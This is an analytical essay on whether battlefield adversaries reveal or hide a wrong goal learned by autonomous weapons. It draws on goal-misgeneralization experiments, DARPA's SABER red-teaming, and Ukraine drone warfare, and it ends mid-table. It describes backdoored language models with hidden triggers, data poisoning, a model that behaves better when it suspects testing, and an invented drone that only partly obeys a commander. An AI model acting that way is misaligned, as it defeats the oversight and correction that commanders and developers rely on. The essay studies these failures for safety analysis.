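# Whether combat enemies reveal or conceal a wrong goal learned by an autonomous agent

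## What a misgeneralized goal is, and what it means for an enemy to reveal it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers first demonstrated it in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. It can happen even when the designers write the reward correctly and check the agent's results carefully, because more than one goal can earn the same reward during training, and the results do not show which one the agent has learned.

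Armed forces have begun to field weapons that choose some of their own actions, and enemies try to make these weapons fail. People disagree about whether this exposes or hides a wrong goal that a weapon has learned. Some think enemies expose it quickly, because they probe the weapon constantly and benefit from every flaw. Others think combat hides it, because commanders blame failures on the enemy, the failures happen amid deliberate deception, and investigators struggle to work out afterwards what went wrong.

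### Two goals, one set of results

The *intended goal* is what the designers wanted the agent to pursue. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that requires nearly the same behaviour in training, and a *distinguishing situation* is one in which the two goals require different behaviour. If training contains no distinguishing situations, good performance cannot show which goal the agent has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals, U and U′, if both have the same set of best policies under all the conditions that training includes. The best policies can differ outside those conditions, and an agent that competently pursues U′ may then do badly at U.

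The standard illustration is an agent that Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained on the video game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The game's character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gave the only reward, worth 10. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. It had kept its skill, but its goal had turned out to be "go right". When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that it had learned to seek the wall.

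A little variety in training would have helped a good deal, though it doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the right goal. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also reports gains from training that seeks out situations that reveal a wrong goal. Variety helped less in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where the reward was a piece of cheese that at first always lay in the top right corner. When the researchers widened the region in which the cheese could appear, the agent kept using the corner as its guide until the region was quite large.

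These results, from 2022, showed that the failure exists in simple networks playing arcade games. They are now part of the subject's history, but the coin remains a teaching example. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses it to explain the problem to national security readers. The paper's military example is a system trained for tactical success that takes no account of escalation.

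### Wrong goal or lack of skill

In a *capability failure*, the agent pursues the right goal but fails through lack of skill, bad sensing or damage. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both a capability failure and goal misgeneralization in the same agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and in training it could follow an expert partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and kept incurring penalties, even though its observations included them. It finished with a score well below zero, while an agent acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

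The anti-expert matters most for the military question because an agent that competently follows the wrong thing, unlike a broken one, may be useful to someone other than its owner.

Shah and colleagues also add a condition that Langosco and colleagues leave out. The agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough to make it do so. Otherwise, they count the case as a capability failure. They use "goal" only to describe behaviour that fits the pursuit of some task, without implying any inner desire.

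Langosco and colleagues estimated how likely it was that a recorded path through a grid came from an agent pursuing some goal rather than from a mechanism with no goal. Under the goal explanation, the probability of a path τ is a weighted sum over candidate goals R, p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), where η(R) is the weight given to each goal beforehand. The other explanation uses a matching sum over mechanisms. The goal explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for an agent that walked competently to the wrong square and about 0.07 for one that got stuck. The method needs a list of candidate goals, and in the grid each accessible square was one. The researchers concede that useful weights are hard to define in general and that the sums soon become intractable in large environments, which would include a battlefield.

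### Evidence from 2026

In a more recent paper, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict which wrong goals an agent will learn. They trained 12 agents in small mazes, each to reach a different one of 12 objects, which came in four shapes and three colours. They then retrained copies of every agent on each of eight second objects, which brought the total to 108 agents. Next they placed each agent in mazes unlike any in its training, with two objects in each maze, some of them in a new colour or shape. They ran every agent 100 times on each of 276 pairings of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

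The agents mostly chose between objects in an orderly way, rather than wandering about or going for whatever most resembled their latest target. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent using the Elo method, which chess federations use to rate players. Under this method, the probability that an agent prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores: 1 / (1 + e^(score B − score A)). Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter about 90% of the time, although training had not required the agents to be consistent about such choices.

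The agents' preferences depended on their whole training history. Shape usually mattered more than colour, which Brown and Young attributed to the type of network. The second stage of training added to what the agents pursued without erasing the values learned in the first, even for features that the second stage never rewarded. A feature common to both stages grew stronger and held back the learning of new ones.

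Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history alone. It gives an object the value v = φ · Sw, where φ lists the object's features, w is a set of ten numbers that change during training, and S is a fixed matrix that captures how readily the network learns each feature and how far it confuses one with another. Each stage of training moves w towards the point where the rewarded object reaches a set value. Other objects also gain value, depending on how similar they are to the rewarded object as measured by S. The model used one set of 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, including extra ones trained with distracting objects in the maze. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two.

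The study tested one type of network, trained using one algorithm in toy mazes with a single random seed per agent, so its figures do not transfer to weapons. The more useful qualitative finding is that a wrong goal can be regular enough for the agent's owner to predict from training records, and for an opponent without those records to infer by watching enough of the agent's choices.

### The corridor drones

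In a hypothetical military example, an air force trains a fleet of drones to keep an air corridor safe for friendly aircraft, and the training score counts the aircraft that come through unharmed. In every exercise the threat comes from missile batteries that aim by radar, so the drones always succeed by finding and destroying radar emitters. They learn the goal "destroy emitters", even though the score never counted emitters destroyed. If it had, the fault would lie in the score, and researchers would call the behavior specification gaming.

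Both goals lead a drone to attack an ordinary radar-guided battery. If a battery keeps its radar off and aims by camera, only a drone with the intended goal would attack it. The goals also lead to different behavior when the enemy sets up a *decoy*, a false target that imitates the signs of a real one. A cheap transmitter placed far from the corridor lures away drones that pursue emitters, while drones with the intended goal would stay near the aircraft.

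In each of these cases, a capability failure could produce flight paths that look identical from the ground. If the drones carry no sensor that could find a silent battery, missing it is a capability failure under the stricter definition of Shah and colleagues. If they chase the transmitter because they mistake it for a radar that threatens the corridor, they are pursuing the right goal on bad information.

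Return and regret help describe the damage. *Return* is how much of the intended goal the agent achieves in a situation, and *regret* is the gap between that and the best possible return in that situation. Suppose that 20 aircraft use the corridor and the drones bring 11 through, when the best possible defence would bring through 18. The return is 11 and the regret is 7. No drone could have prevented the other two losses. Regret measures the shortfall but doesn't show its cause, since a wrong goal and a damaged receiver could each lead to the loss of the same seven aircraft.

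### Four steps, and two audiences

Saying that an enemy "exposes" the drones' wrong goal treats several events as one. Four steps must happen before the exposure helps the air force.

1. *Provoked.* A distinguishing situation occurs, and the drones act on the proxy goal.
2. *Observed.* The air force obtains a record of what they did, in enough detail to show that something was wrong.
3. *Diagnosed.* Investigators identify the goal as the cause and exclude the alternatives, among them *jamming*, which drowns a signal that the agent needs, and *spoofing*, which feeds it a false one.
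4. *Corrected.* Developers change the agent so that it pursues the intended goal, and the change holds in situations other than the one that prompted it.

The view that enemies expose wrong goals depends mainly on the first step, while the view that combat hides them depends on the second and third, so each could be right about its own steps. CNAS supports the first view by noting that conflict tends to produce novel situations, in which hidden misalignment might surface more readily. It also supports the second, because it notes that a system that an adversary has compromised may behave much like a misaligned one.

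All four steps must succeed, so a high chance of provoking the wrong goal cannot make up for a low chance of diagnosing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a single engagement there is a 0.9 chance that the enemy provokes the wrong goal, then a 0.8 chance that the air force observes it, a 0.2 chance that investigators diagnose it and a 0.5 chance that developers correct it. The chance that all four happen is 0.072, or about 7%. An enemy who probed hard enough to make provocation certain would raise that only to 8%, whereas doubling the chance of a correct diagnosis would raise it to about 14%. Over ten independent engagements, the chance of at least one full success rises to about 53%. But the engagements may not be independent, because investigators who blamed jamming the first time may blame it again.

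The enemy needs much less than this. A battery commander who notices that the drones leave the corridor whenever a certain transmitter comes on can exploit the habit at once. He does not need to know whether the cause is a wrong goal or a poor classifier, as long as the drones react the same way again. Revealing a wrong goal to the enemy therefore takes only provocation and the enemy's own observation, while revealing it usefully to the owner takes all four steps. In the worst case for the air force, the enemy may be able to plan around a flaw that the air force does not know it has.

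### Weapons in use, and the missing case

Weapons that select their own targets are in use in 2026, on a small scale. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) reports that drones with AI functions appear to be a small percentage of the millions that Russia and Ukraine have deployed. The machine vision in wide use has only locked on to targets that an operator had already chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a digest of New York Times reporting. Both countries are testing drones that choose their own targets. Russia reportedly fielded one such model, the V2U, in early 2025. In July 2026, an experimental Russian drone that picked its own final target killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided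 Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

No armed force appears to have publicly confirmed that a combat failure was a case of goal misgeneralization. Failures that become public are usually described in other ways. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, lists crashes, lost control of unmanned boats and vulnerability to electronic warfare in the products of Anduril, an American arms company, and treats them as malfunctions. The best-known example of a military drone with a wrong goal was hypothetical. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a simulated drone, sent to destroy missile sites, that killed its operator for calling off strikes. He later said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that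 an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*.

The absence of a confirmed case of a weapon with a wrong goal in combat is weak evidence for either view. Few weapons in service could have produced one, because a drone that only tracks a target picked by a person has little room for a goal of its own. The absence would also be expected if combat hides wrong goals, since investigators would then have attributed the cases to jamming or malfunction. That leaves theory about what enemies and investigators have reason to do, experiments on agents in games and simulations, and analogy with older contests between attackers and defenders.

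## The case that enemies expose a wrong goal quickly

People who expect combat to expose a wrong goal start from the different motives of testers and enemies. A tester looks for flaws because an employer asked, and stops when the money or time runs out, while an enemy soldier looks for them because the weapon may kill him. The full argument has six steps.

1. Enemies have strong motives to make a weapon fail, and many people and many chances with which to try.
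2. They do not have to respect the designers' idea of a reasonable test, so they will create situations that training left out.
3. They gain from any error that they can predict.
4. An agent with a wrong goal makes predictable errors.
5. Enemies will therefore find some of those errors and exploit them repeatedly.
6. The owner will see the losses, and because enemies repeat whatever works, the losses will form a pattern that points to the cause.

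If the argument holds, a wrong goal that years of testing missed should come to light within weeks or months of fighting.

### Why an enemy would find the error

The number of attempts matters because rare situations eventually come up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the corridor drones meet a distinguishing situation on one flight in a thousand. Over n independent flights, the chance of at least one such situation is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance on a single flight. An air force would have only a 39% chance of meeting one in 500 test flights, but a chance above 99.99% in 10,000 combat flights.

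If the exercises never include a missile battery with its radar off, p is zero for that situation, and even a million flights would not reveal how the drones treat such a battery. An enemy does not share the designers' assumptions and may create the situations they left out. A battery commander who has watched the drones destroy his neighbours' radars has a good reason to switch his own off, so war can raise p as well as n.

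Predictability matters because it lets an enemy attack when the drones will fail. Suppose that in testing the drones abandon the corridor on one flight in ten. If they do so at random, an enemy who attacks has a 10% chance of finding the aircraft undefended and cannot know in advance when that will be. If they do so only when a certain transmitter is on, an enemy who has such a transmitter can find the aircraft undefended every time. A test that measured only the average failure rate would not distinguish these two cases. Every drone in a fleet usually carries the same trained network, so the enemy can use whatever he learns from one drone against the rest.

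There is fairly good reason to think that a wrong goal produces errors of this exploitable kind. Brown and Young's maze agents, for example, were largely predictable. CNAS argues that, among larger systems, a merely unreliable one may correct its own mistakes, whereas a misaligned one may keep taking actions that reinforce each other in the wrong direction. Greater capability can make this worse, because a targeting system that has learned to pursue the wrong things gets better at finding them. A more skilful agent may therefore make errors that the enemy can predict more reliably. Researchers have exploited regular errors even in programs that play Go better than any human.

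### Combat compared with in-house red-teaming

An owner could reply that it can hire its own attackers. *Red-teaming* means attacking one's own system, or paying others to attack it, to find its flaws. A prominent military example is SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. The programme is meant to build a model red team that can attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones in realistic conditions.

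DARPA set up the programme because so little was known about the security of battlefield AI. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. The programme's own page, DARPA's *SABER*, states that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems therefore "remain largely unknown". This supports the view that ordinary testing misses a great deal, but it also weakens that view, because there was no public demonstration that an enemy could exploit these flaws reliably in the field.

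The plan described in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lasts about two years. It starts with four months of preparation, followed by nine months with four exercises on ground vehicles, another nine months with four exercises on drones, and a final stage for writing up the lessons. DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. Recent news has been about contracts, including one for BAE Systems in February and one for the software company Kitware in May. Outsiders may not learn much even when the exercises end, because participants need a SECRET clearance and researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish, according to the agency's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

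Combat has a large advantage on *budget*. BAE's contract is worth $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and Kitware (2026) reports $4 million over two years for its own. Each exercise lasts at least seven days, so eight of the minimum length would give the red team 56 days with the machines. An enemy needs no separate testing budget, because every engagement he would fight anyway also shows him how the weapon behaves. Each Ukrainian drone flight gave Russian soldiers something to observe, and Ukraine's forces used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre that draws on 38 interviews.

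Enemies are also more imaginative than red teams, although good red teams can narrow the gap. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises current teams for concentrating on flaws in individual models and overlooking behaviour that emerges when models interact with users and their surroundings. A wrong goal is likely to appear in such interactions. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, has made a similar complaint about military testing, and his teams may attack sensors, training data and the physical surroundings as well as the model.

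However, DARPA has told its teams to assume that the machines operate independently, without swarming, and has ruled out cyber attacks on the defending side's command posts. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, regard formal rules of engagement as a strength of professional red-teaming because they make attackers and defenders accountable to each other, but an enemy has no such rules to follow.

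SABER's choice of target matters even more for goal misgeneralization. The programme concentrates on small "discriminative" models, which classify what a sensor detects as, for example, a vehicle or a tree. An attack that makes such a model mistake a truck for a tree causes a capability failure, so a SABER team could do its job well without ever learning whether a machine had a wrong goal.

The red team has better access to the system than an enemy does. DARPA plans to give its attackers anything from full knowledge of a system's inner workings ("white-box" access) to very little ("hidden-box" access). An enemy usually starts with very little and has to work from what he can observe, intercept or capture. The red team can also examine the training records. Brown and Young were able to predict their agents' preferences from such records.

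Combat is more realistic than an exercise, which also matters for agents that run on large language models because some of these models behave better when they believe they are being tested. CNAS reports that in certain tests Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more. A cyber agent built on such a model could behave well in every exercise but differently against a real intruder.

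Red teams also have a stronger *incentive to report*. DARPA leaves strengthening the defenders' systems outside SABER's scope, but says the attackers will certainly share feedback with the defenders. An enemy has no reason to send feedback, so the agent's owner must work out what went wrong from the losses. Red-teaming is therefore better for recording and explaining a wrong goal, though combat is better for provoking one.

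### What unfamiliar opponents bring out

An older experiment by the US Army's research laboratory gives some direct support to the premise that enemies elicit behaviour not seen in training. Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, trained a simulated evader to escape from three pursuers in an empty two-dimensional arena, while the pursuers learned to catch it. After 100,000 short training episodes, they stopped the evader's learning and replaced the pursuers with scripted ones it had never encountered.

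The researchers used two scripts. A "Chaser" heads at full speed for the evader's current position, and an "Interceptor" heads for the nearest point at which it could cut the evader off. They ran 1,000 long episodes with each of the four possible mixtures of the two in a team of three, and another 1,000 with the original pursuers for comparison.

Against the original pursuers, the evader moved in wide circles with an average radius between 0.75 and 0.85, in an arena that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. Against every scripted team, it moved in much tighter circles, with a radius between 0.50 and 0.55. Sharma and colleagues concluded that a trained agent may have behaviours that nobody can observe until it faces adversaries different from those in training.

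The evader was still doing what its designers had trained it to do when it showed the new behaviour. The original pursuers collided with it 99,700 times over their 1,000 episodes, whereas the best scripted team, three Interceptors, collided with it 1,377 times, and three Chasers only 144 times. The experiment therefore demonstrates unseen behaviour but not a wrong goal.

The collision counts also complicate the wider argument. The scripted teams brought out new behaviour but could do little to exploit it. The team that caught the evader most often had trained alongside it throughout, and saw only the familiar wide circles. To exploit a wrong goal, an enemy needs to be unfamiliar enough to provoke it and to know the agent well enough to take advantage of the resulting behaviour. Real enemies can gain that experience over a long war, which scripted pursuers cannot do, but the experiment does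 not show how long that would take.

CNAS applies the same idea to the systems that armed forces now want to buy. Its March 2026 paper suggests that hidden misalignment might surface in conflict because the situations are unfamiliar and because adversaries will be trying to disrupt the AI. This is a reasonable forecast, but CNAS offers no measurements to support it and acknowledges that researchers have done little work on whether military settings make misaligned behaviour more likely.

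The paper describes an experiment showing that a fault can stay hidden until the right conditions arise. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety tests, then misbehaved when they encountered the trigger. An enemy who tries many inputs has some chance of producing such a trigger by accident, and a better chance if it occurs in ordinary fighting.

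CNAS considers it dangerous for misalignment to surface in war, and a weapon's owner would probably agree, since the weapon may reveal its goal by killing the wrong people. Still, enemies may find flaws that testers had no time to find. CNAS notes that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

### How fast each side adapts in Ukraine

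The war in Ukraine provides the best current evidence on how quickly enemies find weaknesses in each other's machines. In the summer of 2025 Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the research organisation CNA, concluded that both sides were developing new drones and defences in cycles of two weeks to three months, according to an article by David Axe for the think tank CEPA. Molloy, whose study runs to June 2026, also found cycles measured in weeks.

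Axe describes a case from 2025, when most Ukrainian drones still relied on daylight cameras. From October, Russian commanders waited for thick fog before sending armoured vehicles forward, and in early November they broke into Ukrainian lines around the city of Pokrovsk. Ukraine responded by fitting thermal cameras, which can see through fog, to a large share of its small drones. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to about four by the end of the year. The cameras may not account for the whole decline, but the case shows that an enemy can exploit a machine's weakness without building anything, by waiting for weather in which the machine performs badly.

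The contest over control links has lasted longer. In 2023 the radios of small Ukrainian attack drones worked mainly around 868 and 915 megahertz, which made them fairly easy to jam. Anyone with a portable receiver on the right frequency could also watch video sent over an analogue link and see where the drone was heading. By 2025, according to Molloy, the radios used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and digital links that hop between frequencies had made interception much harder. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, and others steer themselves during the final approach.

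Russia's long-range attack drones and Ukraine's defences against them both changed quickly in 2026. Ukraine's defence minister said that the country's interception rate doubled in the first four months of the year, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukrainian civilians face new threat from Russia’s upgraded jet drones*. Cheap interceptor drones helped raise the rate against piston-engined drones to a peak of about 95%, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. Russia then turned to jet-powered models that could outrun the interceptors. Its launches of these rose from about 450 in June to 2,850 in August, according to Outlook India's *Russia’s Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine’s Air-Defence Gap*. At the beginning of the summer, nearly half of the jet-powered drones got through. By early December Ukraine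 was stopping 77.4% of them, according to a General Staff figure reported in Muchitsch (2026), *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*.

These cases strongly support the premises about motive, persistence and speed, but they do not show that any of the weaknesses was a wrong goal. Fog blinds a camera, jamming cuts a radio link, and a slow interceptor cannot catch a fast drone. All three are capability failures, and few of the machines involved had learned any goal. The weaknesses were also easy to guess from outside, because anyone who knows that a drone carries a daylight camera can predict that it will struggle in fog. A wrong goal is not visible in the hardware, so an enemy has to infer it from behaviour, which may take longer.

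The evidence is also selective, because reporters and interviewees describe only the weaknesses that somebody found. A cycle of two weeks to three months measures how soon one side answers the other's last move, not how many flaws both sides have overlooked.

The Ukrainian experience may become more relevant as more machines steer themselves. Jamming has given designers a reason to move decisions from a distant pilot to the machine. As machines make more decisions, enemies looking for weaknesses will more often be probing what a machine has learned.

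### The premises that carry the most weight

Enemies are motivated and quick, so the argument depends mainly on whether a wrong goal produces errors they can notice and use. Brown and Young could watch each agent make thousands of choices in mazes they controlled completely. A battery commander sees far fewer choices, through smoke and bad weather, and doesn't know what the drones' sensors picked up. He also has no reason to pursue an error that doesn't benefit him. An error that escalates the war, as in CNAS's example, could harm both sides.

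The case also depends heavily on the premise that losses will lead the owner to the cause. In Ukraine they often did, because a pilot whose screen fills with fog or static knows roughly what has gone wrong. An autonomous agent may have no pilot to notice. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* lists the difficulty of telling an ordinary AI malfunction from a deliberate attack among its main findings. If aircraft start being lost in the corridor whenever a certain transmitter comes on, the air force will see the pattern, but a new enemy jammer would explain it just as well as a wrong goal.

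## The case that combat hides a wrong goal

People who expect combat to hide wrong goals think investigators choosing between a new enemy jammer and a wrong goal as the cause of a failure will nearly always blame the jammer. Enemy action does cause most failures in war, so investigators have little reason to look further. When a wrong goal does cause a failure, the enemy is often trying to deceive the agent at the time, and the deception explains the failure just as well. The wreckage and records that could settle the question tend to burn or end up in enemy hands.

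Even competent investigators could reach a reasonable conclusion about each failure and still not notice, for an entire war, that the agent had learned the wrong goal.

### An explanation that is usually true

Weapons often fail in Ukraine, usually because of the enemy. Most of the drones Russia launched in late summer and autumn 2024 crashed, were shot down or went off course because of jamming, and fewer than 6% hit a discernible target, according to Associated Press' *Operation False Target* (2024). Over one two-month period, Russia lost nearly half its drones to electronic warfare alone, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. Ukraine's GMLRS rockets, which steer by satellite and inertial navigation, hit their targets nearly 70% of the time in 2022, around 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8% in 2025. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike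 Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, which reports research by the British institute RUSI, attributes the rockets' difficulties in significant part to electronic warfare.

Failures caused by an autonomous drone's wrong goal would be mixed in with these other losses. If wrong goals caused two of every hundred losses, an investigator who always blamed the enemy would be right about the other 98 and would never find the two. To investigate more closely, the air force may have to ground the corridor drones while engineers examine them, which leaves the corridor open. Both the commander and the manufacturer may also prefer to blame jamming rather than the drone.

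People tend to examine the machine sooner when they have no attacker to blame. The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation describes one such case in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). Maven, the US military's system for finding objects in surveillance images, had learned from pictures of the Middle East. When its users tried to follow refugees in Ukraine after Russia invaded, they found it of little use. Satellite images of Ukraine were then added to its training data. The fault was a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal, and the account mentions no enemy interference that could have disguised it.

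A learned targeting system keeps giving confident answers when conditions differ from those in training, and the group argues in the same paper that neither operators nor current systems can reliably spot the wrong ones in real time. Operators trust the machine too readily, especially when they are short of time. When an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the battery's operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. Research cited in the paper suggests that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that the picture keeps improving until about seven seconds. The group therefore wants Congress to require a pause of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon attacks people, with exceptions for urgent defence.

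These timings come partly from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, so they are at best a rough guide to combat. A wrong goal may also be harder to notice than the errors the paper discusses. An alert operator can see that the label does not fit the picture when a drone mistakes a bus for a tank. But when a drone has correctly identified an emitter and is flying towards it, everything on the operator's screen is accurate even if the drone's goal is wrong.

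### Three explanations of one decoy strike

Enemies also work to mislead the agent. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) doubted that AI would give commanders a complete view of the battlefield, because technologies of misdirection seemed to have the advantage. Deception, such as a decoy, makes a wrong goal harder to find.

Suppose a corridor drone leaves its post, flies 30 kilometres to a cheap transmitter in an empty field and destroys it. While it is away, a battery with its radar off shoots down two of the aircraft the drone should have protected. The air force later learns that the transmitter was a decoy, but still does not know why it worked. There are at least three possible explanations.

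1. *Fooled sensors.* The transmitter's signal differed from that of a real battery, but the drone's receiver or classifier missed the difference and reported a missile radar within range of the corridor. The drone pursued the right goal with a faulty picture of the world, which is a capability failure.
2. *False evidence.* The imitation was so good that any receiver of that type would have reported a missile radar. The drone weighed the evidence sensibly and went to remove what looked like a threat to the aircraft. A good human pilot would have done the same.
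3. *Wrong goal.* The drone went because the transmitter was an emitter. It would have gone whether or not the transmitter appeared to threaten the corridor.

A simple calculation shows why the flight path can't be used to tell them apart. Let q be the drone's estimate of the probability that the emitter belongs to a real battery that can reach the corridor. Let L be the number of aircraft such a battery would shoot down if the drone left it alone, and c the number the corridor would lose while the drone was away. A drone that pursues the intended goal should go whenever qL > c, or equivalently q > c/L. If L is four and c is one, both invented values, it should go when q is above 0.25.

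If the sensors were fooled, q might be 0.9 when a working receiver would have given 0.05. If the evidence was false, q might be 0.6, and the decision to go was correct even though it turned out badly. A drone with the wrong goal goes whatever the value of q, even 0.05. The drone takes the same route to the same field in all three cases, because the route depends on where the transmitter is and not on why the drone is going. An air force with only a radar track can therefore see that the drone decided to go, but not the value of q.

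Even a record of q would help only sometimes, because a drone with the wrong goal might also mistake the transmitter for a battery and log the same 0.6 as a drone with the intended goal. A departure is evidence of a wrong goal only when q is low. Many learned agents do not calculate anything like q, because their networks map sensor readings directly to actions.

This makes a decoy awkward to use for distinguishing the wrong goal from the intended one. The decoy triggers the wrong goal but also provides an innocent explanation for the drone's behavior. A better imitation raises q for every drone, so the intended goal would more often have sent the drone to the same field, and the innocent explanation becomes more plausible.

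A long record of decoy strikes does not prove that anything is wrong either. Haun (2019), who flew A-10 attack aircraft over Kosovo in 1999, writes in *Attacking Fielded Forces* that American pilots there did not try very hard to tell decoys from real vehicles. Targets were rare and bombs were plentiful, so it made sense to hit whatever they found and assume it had been a decoy if it disappeared. In terms of the calculation above, c was close to zero, so even a small q justified a strike.

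A video published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The institute mentions it alongside reported glitches in the drone's lock-on mode, and a glitch is probably the right explanation for software that only follows a target. If a drone that chose its own targets made the same turn, the video would not show whether a glitch or a wrong goal caused it.

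### An inquiry that stops at the enemy

An orderly review can easily settle on the innocent explanation. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) uses an invented incident to illustrate a scheme for governing military AI agents. Eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an adversary feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target nearby. Three accept the data. The commander tells all the drones to disregard the target, and two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target.

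Sahoo measures the effect of an order by dividing the change in an agent's behaviour by the change the commander intended. The disobedient drone scores 0.4, below the minimum of 0.6 for a moderate correction. After the commander resets its beliefs about the target, the drone scores 0.88 on a test order.

The review after the mission names the adversary's false data as the root cause. It treats the drone's partial obedience as a calibration issue that calls for stricter tests before drones of that type enter service. Both findings are reasonable, but a drone that had learned to put valuable targets ahead of watching the crossing would have behaved the same way. The reset would have seemed to cure that drone too, because it removed the target the drone was pursuing. Because the incident is invented, it shows only that a careful inquiry could make this mistake, not how often real inquiries would.

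### Compromised and misaligned models

An enemy may also tamper with the agent itself, which gives investigators another explanation to rule out. CNAS notes that compromised and misaligned models can behave alike, and that many of the same tools help to detect and limit both. A compromised agent may even have a wrong goal that the enemy put there. In data poisoning, for example, an enemy alters the examples from which a targeting system learns. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that neither the operator nor the system could detect this in real time, because the system would be working as it was trained to.

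One difference between misalignment and enemy tampering, according to CNAS, is that misalignment can arise without an adversary, but nobody can tell from a single incident whether an adversary was involved. An operator who has to stop the agent hardly needs to know which problem it has, but the people who repair it do. If an air force wrongly concludes that an enemy has tampered with its drones, it will look for the breach, tighten its security and reload the original software, which contains the wrong goal.

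The think tank recommends that the government promote cryptographic methods that would let developers prove how they trained a model without revealing trade secrets. An air force with that proof could rule out some kinds of tampering, but it would still have to consider decoys and jamming.

### Failures that look like successes

In all these cases the air force at least knows that something went wrong, but enemy deception can hide even that. Russian outlets once shared a video of a Lancet hitting what people at first assumed was a real Ukrainian Su-25 attack jet at an airbase near Kryvyi Rih. The jet was a decoy, according to The War Zone's *Ukrainian Su-25 Struck By Lancet Drone Was An Elaborate Decoy*. A corridor drone that destroyed a fake radar could likewise send back a picture of a burning target.

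NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999 shows how hard it can be to find out what an air force has hit. Serbian forces in Kosovo, which were among the targets, hid their vehicles in woods, barns and villages and set out dummy weapons. The numbers below come from *Disjointed War*, a RAND history of the campaign; the U.S. Department of Defense's after-action report (2000); and a British minister's written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 2000).

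| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon briefing, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 | *Disjointed War* |
| Strikes that pilots reported | 181 | 317 | 857 | U.S. Department of Defense |
| Strikes that NATO judged successful, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 | *Disjointed War* |
| Vehicles whose destruction NATO confirmed on the ground | 26 | 12 | not given | Hansard |
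| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 | *Disjointed War* |

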